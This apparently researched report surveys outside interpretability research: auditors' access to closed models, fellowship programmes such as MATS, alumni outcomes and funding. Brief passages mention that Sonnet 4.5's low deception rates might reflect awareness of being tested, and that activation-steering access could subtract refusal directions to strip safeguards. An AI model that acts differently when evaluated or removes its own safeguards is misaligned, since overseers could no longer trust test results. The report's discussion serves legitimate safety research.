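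The experiment used ordinary methods, and a MATS fellow could run a similar one on an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars, but that would not answer the question about Sonnet 4.5. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that the outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had at most a week with Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Apollo raised the same worry, that the low rates of deception might reflect awareness of being tested, and reading more of the model's answers would not have settled it.

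### The case for deeper access

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for access to model internals in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors can't try every possible input, so they can miss a hidden behaviour that a rare phrase triggers. If they see only inputs and outputs, they may also mistake the cause of a model's behaviour. With access to activations and gradients (which show how each internal number affects the result), they can search for hidden behaviours directly. Casper and colleagues proposed that companies provide this access through an interface or on company premises, without releasing the weights.

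Bucknall and Trager examined what kind of model access researchers used in 66 safety papers, 25 of them on interpretability. Of those 25, 14 studied models belonging to the researchers' own organisation, nine used open-source models, two mixed several kinds of access, and none relied on a commercial interface alone. The sample overrepresents internal models because it started from the publications of five organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and added papers that cited those publications. Even so, the absence of studies relying only on a commercial interface suggests that such access is rarely enough for interpretability research.

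They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly at universities, said access had decided whether a project went ahead. One gave the example of variable binding, where a user tells a model that x stands for one thing and y for another and then uses the letters. In 2023, GPT-4 did this easily but open models struggled, so there was little point in looking inside the open models to see how it worked. That reason for needing access is much weaker now that open-weight models can do this and much more. The argument for access now rests on questions about particular closed models, like the one about Sonnet 4.5.

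The "research API" that Bucknall and Trager recommended would not have helped interpretability researchers much. Its core features were better information about the model, output scores, stable versions, fine-tuning and access to related models of different sizes. Bucknall and Trager suggested adding access to activations later if interpretability methods became reliable enough to justify the risk.

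### What the companies fear

Developers worry first about theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report by the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, lists risks including stolen weights, stolen passwords, accidental leaks and outsiders tampering with a model. The project drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier labs, and was supported by Google. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic defend restrictions on weights as a way to prevent misuse.

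Even output scores can reveal confidential details of a model, as Charnock and colleagues note, citing a 2024 study by Nicholas Carlini and others. Suppose an invented model computes its scores from two final activations and one row of weights for each of three words: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third score is always the sum of the first two, whatever the prompt. Someone who collects enough scores can infer from this pattern that the model has only two final activations. The same method would reveal that Pythia-1b has 2,048. This number is part of the model's design, but knowing it is far from enough to copy the model.

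In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), David Bau, who leads NDIF, proposed guarding against weight theft by limiting how much data leaves the host's server. This is possible because most experiments need to return very little data. If the limit were 10 GB a day across all users, copying an 810 GB model would use the entire allowance for 81 days, and the host would notice. Bau also suggested that a neutral organisation could run the service.

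A download limit seems to protect well against theft but poorly against misuse. Researchers can find directions in a model's activations that make it refuse harmful requests, and anyone who can change activations could subtract them. Permission to steer a model is therefore close to permission to remove its safeguards, which a download limit does not prevent. Reading activations is much less dangerous, so a company could start cautiously by allowing probes before steering.

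Stricter security may make remote access harder to arrange. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would confine mechanistic interpretability on protected models to isolated networks, each in a single building and running only authorised software. Code could still go in through controlled channels. An outsider's intervention graph, built from a fixed set of operations, would be easier to approve than a free-form program, but company staff would still have to approve it. Charnock and colleagues consider security and this burden on staff the two main obstacles, and think established safeguards from other industries can probably deal with both.

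### Access schemes in 2026

The largest scheme gives academics no access to model internals. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 of them free use of ChatGPT, part of a commitment it values at more than $250 million through 2027. Axios reports that the programme serves mathematics and the sciences broadly and does not meet AI researchers' central request for weights and training data. It may still help them write code and run experiments. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, treats such help as important in its own right, because lab employees may increasingly have access to stronger models than outsiders do. Anthropic's programme for outside safety researchers typically gave $1,000 in API credits, according to a 2025 description by the Future of Life Institute.

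Professional evaluators get more attention, but often no more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes text-only access as typical of current outside evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It also commits signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components where appropriate, but doesn't define "appropriate". To fill that gap, Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, propose three levels of access, of which only the highest includes full access to activations and gradients. Even if companies adopted that level, it would benefit organisations checking for dangerous capabilities before a release, and a doctoral student studying how Claude represents grammar would have no claim to it.

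A few individuals have had much more access. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic had given Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, the same access as an employee. Such access allows far more than credits do, but it depends on the company's trust in one person, and anyone else would need a similar invitation to check the work on the same model.

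## Mentorship programmes and what became of their participants

Very few outsiders will ever have the access to a closed model that a lab's employees have, but newcomers can meet weekly with a lab's researchers by joining a fellowship programme. The main example is MATS, which reported in early 2026 that 446 fellows had taken part over four years and had co-written more than 150 papers, and that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. These figures cover all of AI safety, not just interpretability, as does the conference count that ranked MATS first by primary attribution.

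### From application to paper

In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 got offers, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of 31 linked analyses in *MATS fellow selection* (2026). The set lists no author, but it uses application scores and mentors' evaluations from MATS's internal records, so MATS or someone working with its data must have produced it. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, which seem more reliable.

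A language model did much of the early sorting. In the empirical track, which includes interpretability, it graded each applicant's skills, and MATS combined the grades into a score:

T = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

score = 0.50 × research × relevance + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience relates directly to the projects they chose, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. A physicist who got 9 out of 10 for research, 4 for machine learning, 7 for software, 10 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills would have a T of 6.1. If physics counted as distant, their score would be 5.9, whereas someone with the same grades and direct experience would get 7.7. Mathematics makes up only 7% of the score, but interpretability mentors gave it a lot of weight, so the screen may remove some applicants they would have wanted.

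After this sorting, 804 applicants reached the mentors, who interviewed some of them, set work tests and ranked 189.

Neel Nanda selects his fellows separately. For the round that began in autumn 2025, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* asked applicants to spend 12 to 20 hours on a research task. About 32 would join a paid five-week online phase, and about eight of those would go on to 12 weeks in Berkeley. The online phase ended with a two-week sprint in which candidates worked in pairs on a small project, and the results largely decided who went on. A sprint lets beginners who have the time compete on their work instead of their CVs. Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that five of his eight scholars in an earlier round had started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability.

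According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, Anthropic mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows try out ideas for about a week, then list their preferences. From the second week each fellow has a project, and the person who pitched it is the main mentor. Other mentors set the direction in advance or bring a shortlist. A fellow may therefore lead every experiment in a paper without having come up with the research question.

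Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week and answer messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps with stalled projects, plans and deadlines. Fellows write a research plan around the middle of the programme and present a poster at the end.

Ten or twelve weeks is rarely long enough to finish a paper. MATS found that fellows in its winter 2023–24 round felt they had only just built up momentum when the main programme ended. Those who stayed on used the extra months to finish experiments and write papers. The deadlines for NeurIPS and for the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML fell a week apart in May 2024.

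The MATS extension now lasts six to twelve months. To join, fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers judge their plan and poster without knowing whose work it is. MATS (2026) says that about 75% of fellows continue and that the extension accounts for about 60% of all fellows' time in the programme, so a typical MATS paper takes many months of work.

### Other programmes

ARENA, a course of about five weeks in London, is for people earlier in their careers. Its 30 or so participants do programming exercises, including some in interpretability, instead of writing papers, so papers are a poor measure of success at this stage. One MATS alumnus would have preferred to attend MATS a year later, after learning more machine learning at ARENA.

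LASR Labs, also in London, is more like MATS. It takes 12 to 16 people for about three months, and they write papers in small teams under a supervisor. LASR Labs has said in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Each round is so small that a few people's career choices can change that percentage a lot.

SPAR is a part-time, remote programme that runs for about three months at a time, so students and people with jobs can take part. It listed 137 projects for spring 2026, which shows how much mentoring it offers but not how many projects produce results. In one project, two Berkeley researchers aimed to detect deception and power-seeking from a model's activations and halt the model before it acted. EleutherAI runs a smaller programme, the five-week online *Summer of Open AI Research*, for people with little research experience.

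The Anthropic Fellows Program is full-time and lasts four months. According to the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, a listing of such opportunities, it provides about $15,000 a month for computing, and over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time. That is a very good result for a company looking for staff, but it could be a loss for outside research.

### What alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since joining MATS, 68% had published alignment research, but most commonly as a LessWrong post.

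If none of the alumni who didn't answer the survey had published, the share for all alumni would be 31%, and if all of them had, it would be 85%. The true figure is probably somewhat below 68%, because people who have left the field have less reason to respond.

Independent research can also be a hard way to live. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

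MATS reported most frankly on its 2024 extension. Of the 36 fellows, it says about 75% published a paper, post or code. It also reports that 57% published peer-reviewed papers, but describes this in one place as a share of all fellows and in another as a share of those who published anything, which would be 43% of all fellows. Of the 18 fellows who answered questions about their careers five months later, 11 were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and had done so, although most had hoped to. It called the unemployment a partial failure in how it prepared fellows to leave.

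A larger survey followed in the third quarter of 2025. MATS received 123 responses, which would be 28% of the 446 fellows it reported a few months later. The published table covers 106 of the respondents. Combining its rows gives 68 people (64%) who had published something since the programme and 35 (33%) who had a paper at a leading conference.

The employment columns are much less believable. They imply that 101 of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 must have done both. This is possible only if the table counts labs as safety organisations or if a column is mislabelled. The accompanying text instead puts 50% to over 80% of each cohort at AI safety organisations. It also plays down skills as a benefit of MATS, although the list beside it ranks skills first, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). The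 employment figures are therefore too unreliable to show how many alumni work at frontier labs.

MATS's headline figure of 80% covers only alumni who graduated before 2025, according to a notice MATS sent to a mailing list for language researchers. By December 2026, MATS was reporting a figure of 75% for alumni from before 2026, along with more than 215 publications. The later figure includes people who had finished more recently and may still have been looking for work, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the programme got worse.

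### Time and selection

Publication records avoid the problem of who answers a survey. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another of the linked analyses, counts how many fellows had at least one publication by May 2026. It lists each person under the last phase they attended:

| Round | Main programme only | Stayed for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
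| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2025 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | none yet |

The 14% for winter 2026 is almost no evidence about those fellows, because they had finished only six weeks earlier. A companion page, *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, also attributes the apparent decline mostly to the shorter time since later cohorts finished. Mentors' ratings, which don't depend on publication delays, stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026.

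In every round, fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to publish. The extra months surely helped, but mentors and reviewers had chosen these fellows because their work looked promising, so many of them might have published anyway.

The same problem is more severe for MATS as a whole. MATS accepts about one applicant in 17, and people who can get in have good prospects without it. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined would often have found another way into the field.

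In the same alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 10% thought MATS had brought it forward by more than six months. These answers are limited evidence of the programme's effect, because "possibly" is a weak claim and alumni cannot observe the careers they would otherwise have had. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded and runs Apollo Research, has said that it almost certainly would not exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

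### Following the people who just missed out

A better test would compare fellows with applicants who nearly became fellows. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It relies on the fact that people just above and just below a cut-off are usually very similar, except that only one group gets the place:

effect = average outcome just above the cut-off − average outcome just below it

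The data for such a test already exist. In summer 2026 mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. If a mentor had room for two fellows, the people ranked second and third probably differed little. *MATS fellow selection* supports this assumption. In three rounds, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows' work. One commercial coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Such noisy selection makes it fairer to compare people who got offers with those on the waiting list.

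Researchers could look up where both groups worked 18 months later and what they had published, mostly from public records. If 65% of those just above the line worked in AI safety, against 55% of those just below, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, the study would need about 375 people on each side. With 63 on each side, it could reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more. To reach 375, MATS would have to combine about six rounds, or several programmes would have to pool their data.

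Some complications would remain. People on a waiting list may get in later or join another programme, which would make the effect look smaller, and each mentor has a separate cut-off. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, and a programme could fairly object that most of its value comes from a few exceptional fellows. It also would not show whether an employer who hired a fellow could have found someone equally good. A lottery among borderline candidates would give cleaner evidence, but mentors are volunteers and want to choose whom they work with.

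The comparison is worth making despite these objections. MATS, ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows Program all reject some applicants, and none has published a study of what those applicants did next. Until one does, it is reasonable to believe that fellowships help, but there is no sound estimate of how much.

### Interpretability's share of the projects

Interpretability's share of MATS has fallen since its peak. For summer 2023, MATS reported that a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. In winter 2023–24, 52% of presentations featured interpretability research. MATS thought this was too much, and for winter 2025 it shifted places towards evaluations and the oversight and control of AI systems.

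The latest count is for the winter 2026 round. MATS (2026) sorted the posters from its closing symposium into six categories. Interpretability was still the largest, with 17 of 54 posters (31%), and oversight and control had 13.

These measures differ, so the fall from 52% to 31% is only approximate. A presentation could "feature" interpretability while being mainly about something else, whereas each poster went into a single category. The 2023 figure counts only mechanistic work, while the 2026 category includes projects on whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted as well as projects on circuits and probes.

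More recent rounds have added subjects further from interpretability, such as the tracks for biosecurity and founding organisations that MATS introduced in autumn 2026. Interpretability mentors are still taking fellows. They include Lee Sharkey, who works at Goodfire on breaking a model's parameters into understandable parts, and the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which wants fellows with strong mathematics to help explain neural networks mechanistically. The number of places has also grown, so even if a smaller share goes to interpretability, the amount of interpretability research may not fall much.

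### Too few mentors, or too few good ones

Programmes can't grow without people to supervise their fellows. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lacked senior researchers who could mentor junior ones. It also said that AI was raising the standard junior people had to meet to be useful. MATS trains junior researchers, so it has an interest in how people see this problem.

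MATS's own admissions figures seem to support the opposite conclusion. For winter 2025, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS took about 40 mentors and 80 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 115 mentor applicants for the following summer, of whom at most 57 can have been accepted. MATS's *Summer 2026* had 100 mentors for 120 fellows.

Both accounts can be true, because many people are willing to mentor but fewer are good at it. In the 2024 survey, alumni got the most from mentors who had both time and experience, and the least from mentors who had little of one or the other. Supervising also takes experienced researchers away from their own work, and in winter 2023–24 nearly all mentors expected one more fellow to slow their projects. The shortage therefore seems to be of experienced supervisors with free time. Fellows can partly make up for this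 by helping each other, and 82% of alumni rated their peers as a major part of the value of MATS, compared with 72% for mentorship.

Some former fellows become mentors. Arthur Conmy was one of Nanda's scholars and now has his own stream. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he will also interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda can't take. Nina Panickssery wrote a paper at MATS, joined Anthropic, and later mentored for both SPAR and MATS.

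### When alumni join the labs

Careers like Panickssery's raise the question of whether fellowships strengthen outside research or mainly recruit for frontier labs. Nobody has a reliable count of how many alumni have moved to these labs. The clearest figure is the 40% from Anthropic's first cohort, but a lab runs that programme. *Autumn 2026* tells applicants that fellows with Anthropic mentors often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research. The 2024 extension survey, however, found that almost nobody who wanted a lab job had got one.

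Labs' hiring of alumni arguably drains outside research, because those who join stop leading outside work, often just after learning how to do it. One respondent to the 2024 survey was pausing a PhD to join a safety team at Anthropic, and planned to stay away from the PhD for the foreseeable future. A university that loses such a student may also lose a future professor who would have trained others for decades. Some alumni don't stay in safety research. Two told MATS that they worked on pretraining at Anthropic, though one combined it with alignment.

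People at labs can do things that outsiders can't, such as patching activations in Claude, and many of them keep working with outsiders. Conmy helped supervise *Thought Anchors* while at Google DeepMind, and Nanda's team there supplied Gemma Scope for the outside tests of sparse autoencoders. Not all alumni go to labs. About 10% have co-founded organisations, and one 2024 fellow co-founded Decode Research, the non-profit behind Neuronpedia.

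The effect of researchers joining labs on the amount of outside research depends largely on whether they keep mentoring. Suppose a researcher who would have led one paper a year outside joins a lab and supervises two fellows a year, who each write a paper they would not otherwise have written. Outside research then has a net gain of one paper a year. If the researcher stops mentoring, it loses one. A single round has had 100 mentors, many of them from labs, so the effect so far is probably positive.

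The effect on the field's independence is more worrying. When mentors pitch the projects, fellows tend to study what the mentors' employers find interesting, and a fellow who hopes for a job at Anthropic has little reason to spend the summer criticising a method Anthropic favours. MATS fellows did run one of the critical tests of sparse autoencoders, with Nanda as senior author, which partly answers this concern. But Nanda was unusually willing to see his own team's tools fail, and the field can't count on every mentor to be.

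MATS is opening a residency in winter 2027 for experienced researchers who want to stay independent and choose their own direction. Residents will get four to eight weeks of support afterwards while they decide what to do next.

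## Who pays for the work and maintains the tools

A fellow who wants to stay independent after a programme ends needs another source of income. Professors and doctoral students usually have a university salary or stipend. Independent researchers, small non-profits and free-software maintainers more often rely on a few philanthropic funds, most of which aim to reduce the dangers of advanced AI.

### Where the money comes from

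Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funds. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The estimates in the table cover giving to AI safety as a whole and come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in summer 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
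| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4 million |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied 74% of the money in 2025 and would supply 56% in 2026. Both shares are rough because Coefficient's 2025 total leaves out grants it did not make public, the 2026 column is mostly forecasts, and some money may be counted twice where funders give through one another.

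Small funds are important to individuals despite their modest totals. Manifund, a website that publishes every application and grant, made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. Coefficient made 226, averaging $1.8 million, and Schmidt Sciences, which mainly supports academics, made 27, averaging $370,000. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), at about $3 million a year according to the bulletin, has specialised in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.

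Only part of the total pays for technical research, and interpretability gets only part of that. Coefficient's technical safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient recommended $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI for interpretability research led by Nora Belrose. David Bau's group at Northeastern received $562,128 over two years from Open Philanthropy, then another $1,095,017 in May 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research*. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists a further $116,072 for the university in 2023.

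Open Philanthropy also gave $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger for research, free course materials and mentoring, according to its *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work*. It gave Neel Nanda $70,000 as an independent researcher. The six grants total $5.2 million, just over 1% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 alone, though they are not its only interpretability grants.

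### Six months on $40,000

The LTFF made 327 payments worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000, according to *April 2023*, a report on its grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Six months of an independent researcher's time has often cost about that much. The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and paid Arthur Conmy $52,000 for six months of work with Nanda.

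The calculations below are for a hypothetical researcher in California who gets $40,000 for six months. They assume living costs of $5,000 a month, a 25% tax rate and the November 2026 price of an H100. The living costs are the low end of Johnny Lin's budget for Neuronpedia, in Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, which allowed $5,000 to $7,000 a month for rent, insurance and other living costs.

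| Item | Six months |
|---|---|
| Grant | $40,000 |
| Tax | −$10,000 |
| Living costs | −$30,000 |
| 480 hours on an H100 | −$1,416 |
| Balance | −$1,416 |

The researcher ends up slightly in debt, with nothing saved for a pension or for the weeks before the next grant. In a city where $3,500 a month is enough to live on, the same grant would leave about $7,600. Rent therefore matters far more than the price of GPUs, at least for experiments of this size. Some grants pay for computing separately. Longterm Wiki lists an LTFF grant to Yuxiao Li for independent interpretability research, with a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for computing. At current prices, $10,000 would rent an H100 for almost 3,400 hours.

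Frontier labs pay much more. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), EleutherAI's head, Stella Biderman, describes employees whose pay tripled or quadrupled when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired them. The grant is worth $80,000 a year, so a similar raise would bring the researcher's pay to between $240,000 and $320,000. Top researchers earn over $1 million a year, so they would earn the whole grant in about two weeks.

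### What a short grant encourages

The LTFF's median response time in the 2023 report was 29 days, so a grantee on a six-month grant who wants no gap in income must apply again after about five months. They may spend the first few weeks choosing a question, which leaves perhaps four months to produce something worth showing. This gives grantees an incentive to try a new method on a small model rather than attempt a slow replication or a study that may find nothing, though the effect on their choices is hard to measure.

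Some funders take months to decide and others take days, according to *Find funding fast*. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its own income and put on hold about 40% of the grants it would normally have made, starting with the weakest. One applicant reported sending two emails in four months without a reply. Applicants can wait that long if they have savings, but anyone who has just lived on the budget above probably has to take a job.

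Short grants do less harm when a funder keeps renewing them and lets grantees change direction. The stated purpose of one of Smith's stipends was to build language-model tools for alignment researchers. The fund's support also led to the 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, which Smith wrote with Hoagy Cunningham, another of the fund's grantees, and three others. The fund might not have supported that paper if it had held Smith strictly to the original plan. EleutherAI provided computing for the paper, and OpenAI provided GPT-4 credits.

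### Four maintainers in four years

Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic and becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he puts it in the documentation. Joseph Bloom maintained it after him. In March 2024 Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience, to take over, and Meyer started part-time in April. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes a backlog of proposed changes, many of which had gone a long time without a reply. He dealt with all of them in the first month, merging about 30 from some 20 contributors, but many reported problems were still open.

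In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 to work on version 3 of the library for two months, plus $3,000 for a helper. Nanda, who had suggested the application, paid the full $13,000 from a budget that Manifund lets him give away. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that his own projects would benefit. Meyer later found enough money to work full-time until the end of the year.

Jonah Larson, who knew Meyer from an earlier job, began contributing that autumn and became the main maintainer in February 2026. Larson says only that Meyer needed to step back, so it is unclear whether the funding was a reason. The library has done well through these changes, since version 3 is its biggest release. But the last two maintainers both came to it through personal contacts, and no institution was responsible for finding a successor if those contacts had failed.

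### Why upkeep is harder to fund than a paper

A software library needs work whenever someone releases a new kind of model, even if nobody wants a new feature, whereas a published paper needs almost no upkeep. The library's benefits are also divided among many users. In 2025 a supporter of Meyer's application counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and Apollo Research. If the owner of each had paid $10 a month, they would have covered Meyer's $5,000 a month, but each could use the library for free and had little reason to pay.

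Nanda's donations give a rough idea of how one well-informed donor divides money. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* lists about $587,000 in donations over more than two years. At least $101,000 went to interpretability research, while the libraries TransformerLens and SAELens together got $19,800. One research project on sparse autoencoders got $55,000 for four to six months, or between $9,000 and $14,000 a month. That money may have covered computing or more than one person, so it is only loosely comparable to Meyer's monthly rate. Nanda created one of the two libraries and argues publicly for funding such tools, so other donors probably give them a smaller share.

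Lin wanted $250,000 to run the Neuronpedia website for a year. The budget included $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, and $3,000 a month for contractors, with the rest covering Lin's living costs. A year of servers and databases could cost as much as a six-month research grant. Lin was working more than 70 hours a week and doing everything from programming to looking for grants.

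Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500 from Manifund in July 2023, for a working demonstration that Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, thought would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 in engineers' time. Neuronpedia later warned in a post that a three-month grant was about to run out and that Lin was already paying some of the bills. All the grant money was gone by February 2024, and the LTFF then provided funding. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) also thanks two other funds and OpenAI's Superalignment team.

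The same post describes a decision to stop most major changes for two months so that Lin's team could clean up and document the code and let other people run their own copies. This made the project less dependent on Lin, but left few new features to show anyone who judged the project by them.

### EleutherAI's finances

An institution can spread this work over several people and grants. EleutherAI began in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in public. Its members released a large training dataset and then a series of models when outsiders could download few others. EleutherAI became a non-profit in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers.

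EleutherAI's budget was under $3 million in early 2025, with support from Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network and the companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she had turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status. She wants some AI experts to have no financial stake in the technology's commercial success.

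That independence depends on small financial reserves. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile in an online directory of non-profits, lists annual revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000. If spending roughly matches revenue, the assets would last about three and a half months. The grant for Belrose's work averages $660,000 a year, nearly a quarter of the revenue, so losing a grant of that size would quickly lead to layoffs.

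Volunteers can do a lot without a budget. EleutherAI ran its first summer research programme in August 2025 at short notice and with no money. More than 500 people applied, 142 got places and 99 were still active at the end. The 12 projects led to at least four workshop papers, and most of the participants who worked on those papers had never published before. The mentors included researchers from EleutherAI and the company Cohere, though, so employers or grants were presumably paying many of them.

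### When a funder changes its mind

The money comes from fewer sources than the list of funders suggests. In 2023 Open Philanthropy matched donations to the LTFF up to $3.5 million, according to EA Funds, which runs the LTFF. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, got its first money from Moskovitz, the LTFF and Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A researcher turned down by one of these funds can apply to another, but if Moskovitz or Tallinn changed his mind, it would affect several of them.

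The LTFF is closing in 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that few others funded AI safety when the LTFF started in 2017, whereas several funders now make many grants for technical work and for people changing careers. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and promises to make fast, early grants and to tolerate failure. *AI safety funder bulletin* warned applicants of possible delays during the transition, and a three-month delay would be half the length of a typical stipend.

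Universities protect most academics from such changes. About three quarters of the safety papers at the leading conferences had no verified link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, so much of that work would continue if Coefficient stopped giving. Public money has also filled a gap in hosting large models. The US National Science Foundation supports NDIF, whose team includes three software engineers and an outreach manager. Philanthropy had been funding Bau's research since 2022, so it seems to have helped build a group that could win public money.

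Governments and companies also hire people who trained on small grants. Bloom, who got $25,000 from Manifund in 2023, now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*. The job provides a steadier income than a series of stipends, but it doesn't pay anyone to maintain TransformerLens. Companies have given credits and some cash, but they have also hired away EleutherAI staff.

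### Speed and narrowness

A few funders who shared contacts and aims could act quickly on little evidence. Bloom had worked independently for only six months when he received $25,000, which paid for six more. He used it to release SAELens and to work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. In August 2023 Manifund's donors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research organisation. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million.

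Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* values that first $143,000 at $7.6 million today, as if it were a stake in a company. The calculation measures how much a later funder was willing to pay, not the value of the research. Manifund was also raising money and picked its best results. Still, the examples show that small, early grants can keep people working until larger funders notice them.

Funders with similar tastes may all back the same idea, and sparse autoencoders are the obvious example. The LTFF supported the outsiders' first paper on them and later Neuronpedia, which had by then switched from its game to sparse autoencoders. Nanda gave at least $70,000 to projects on them before the critical tests of 2025. But labs and conferences were just as keen on the method, so the funders may have followed the trend more than they set it. The largest funder also paid Belrose, who co-wrote one of the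 critical tests, and Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction, the rival academic approach that mechanistic researchers had been accused of ignoring.

The concentration of funding has probably narrowed the range of people funded more than the range of methods. Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than applications. Manifund argues that any one grantmaker's knowledge is limited by their contacts, location and expertise, so it gives budgets to many part-time donors. Its 13 donors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund says many of its best donors have been lab employees, who know a lot of promising young researchers but not necessarily those at a university far from London or San Francisco.

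More of the field's funding may soon come from wealth created by the AI labs. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, Manifund is asking lab employees to fund part of the budgets they give away, and EA Funds expects large new donations. This would make the field less dependent on Coefficient, but it would also tie many grants to the value of a few AI companies. A fall in their share prices could then shrink several funders' budgets at once.

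## Which questions suit outside researchers

Funders, mentors and employers influence what outside researchers study, but researchers also argue openly about which questions outsiders should work on. In a guide for newcomers, last updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability an unusually easy field to learn alone. Teaching materials are plentiful, experiments need little computing power, and results come quickly. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.

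One of his exercises is to build a steering vector for happiness from 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, which a language model can write. The student adds the vector while GPT-2 small generates text, then has another model rate how cheerful the text is. The exercise should cost well under a dollar.

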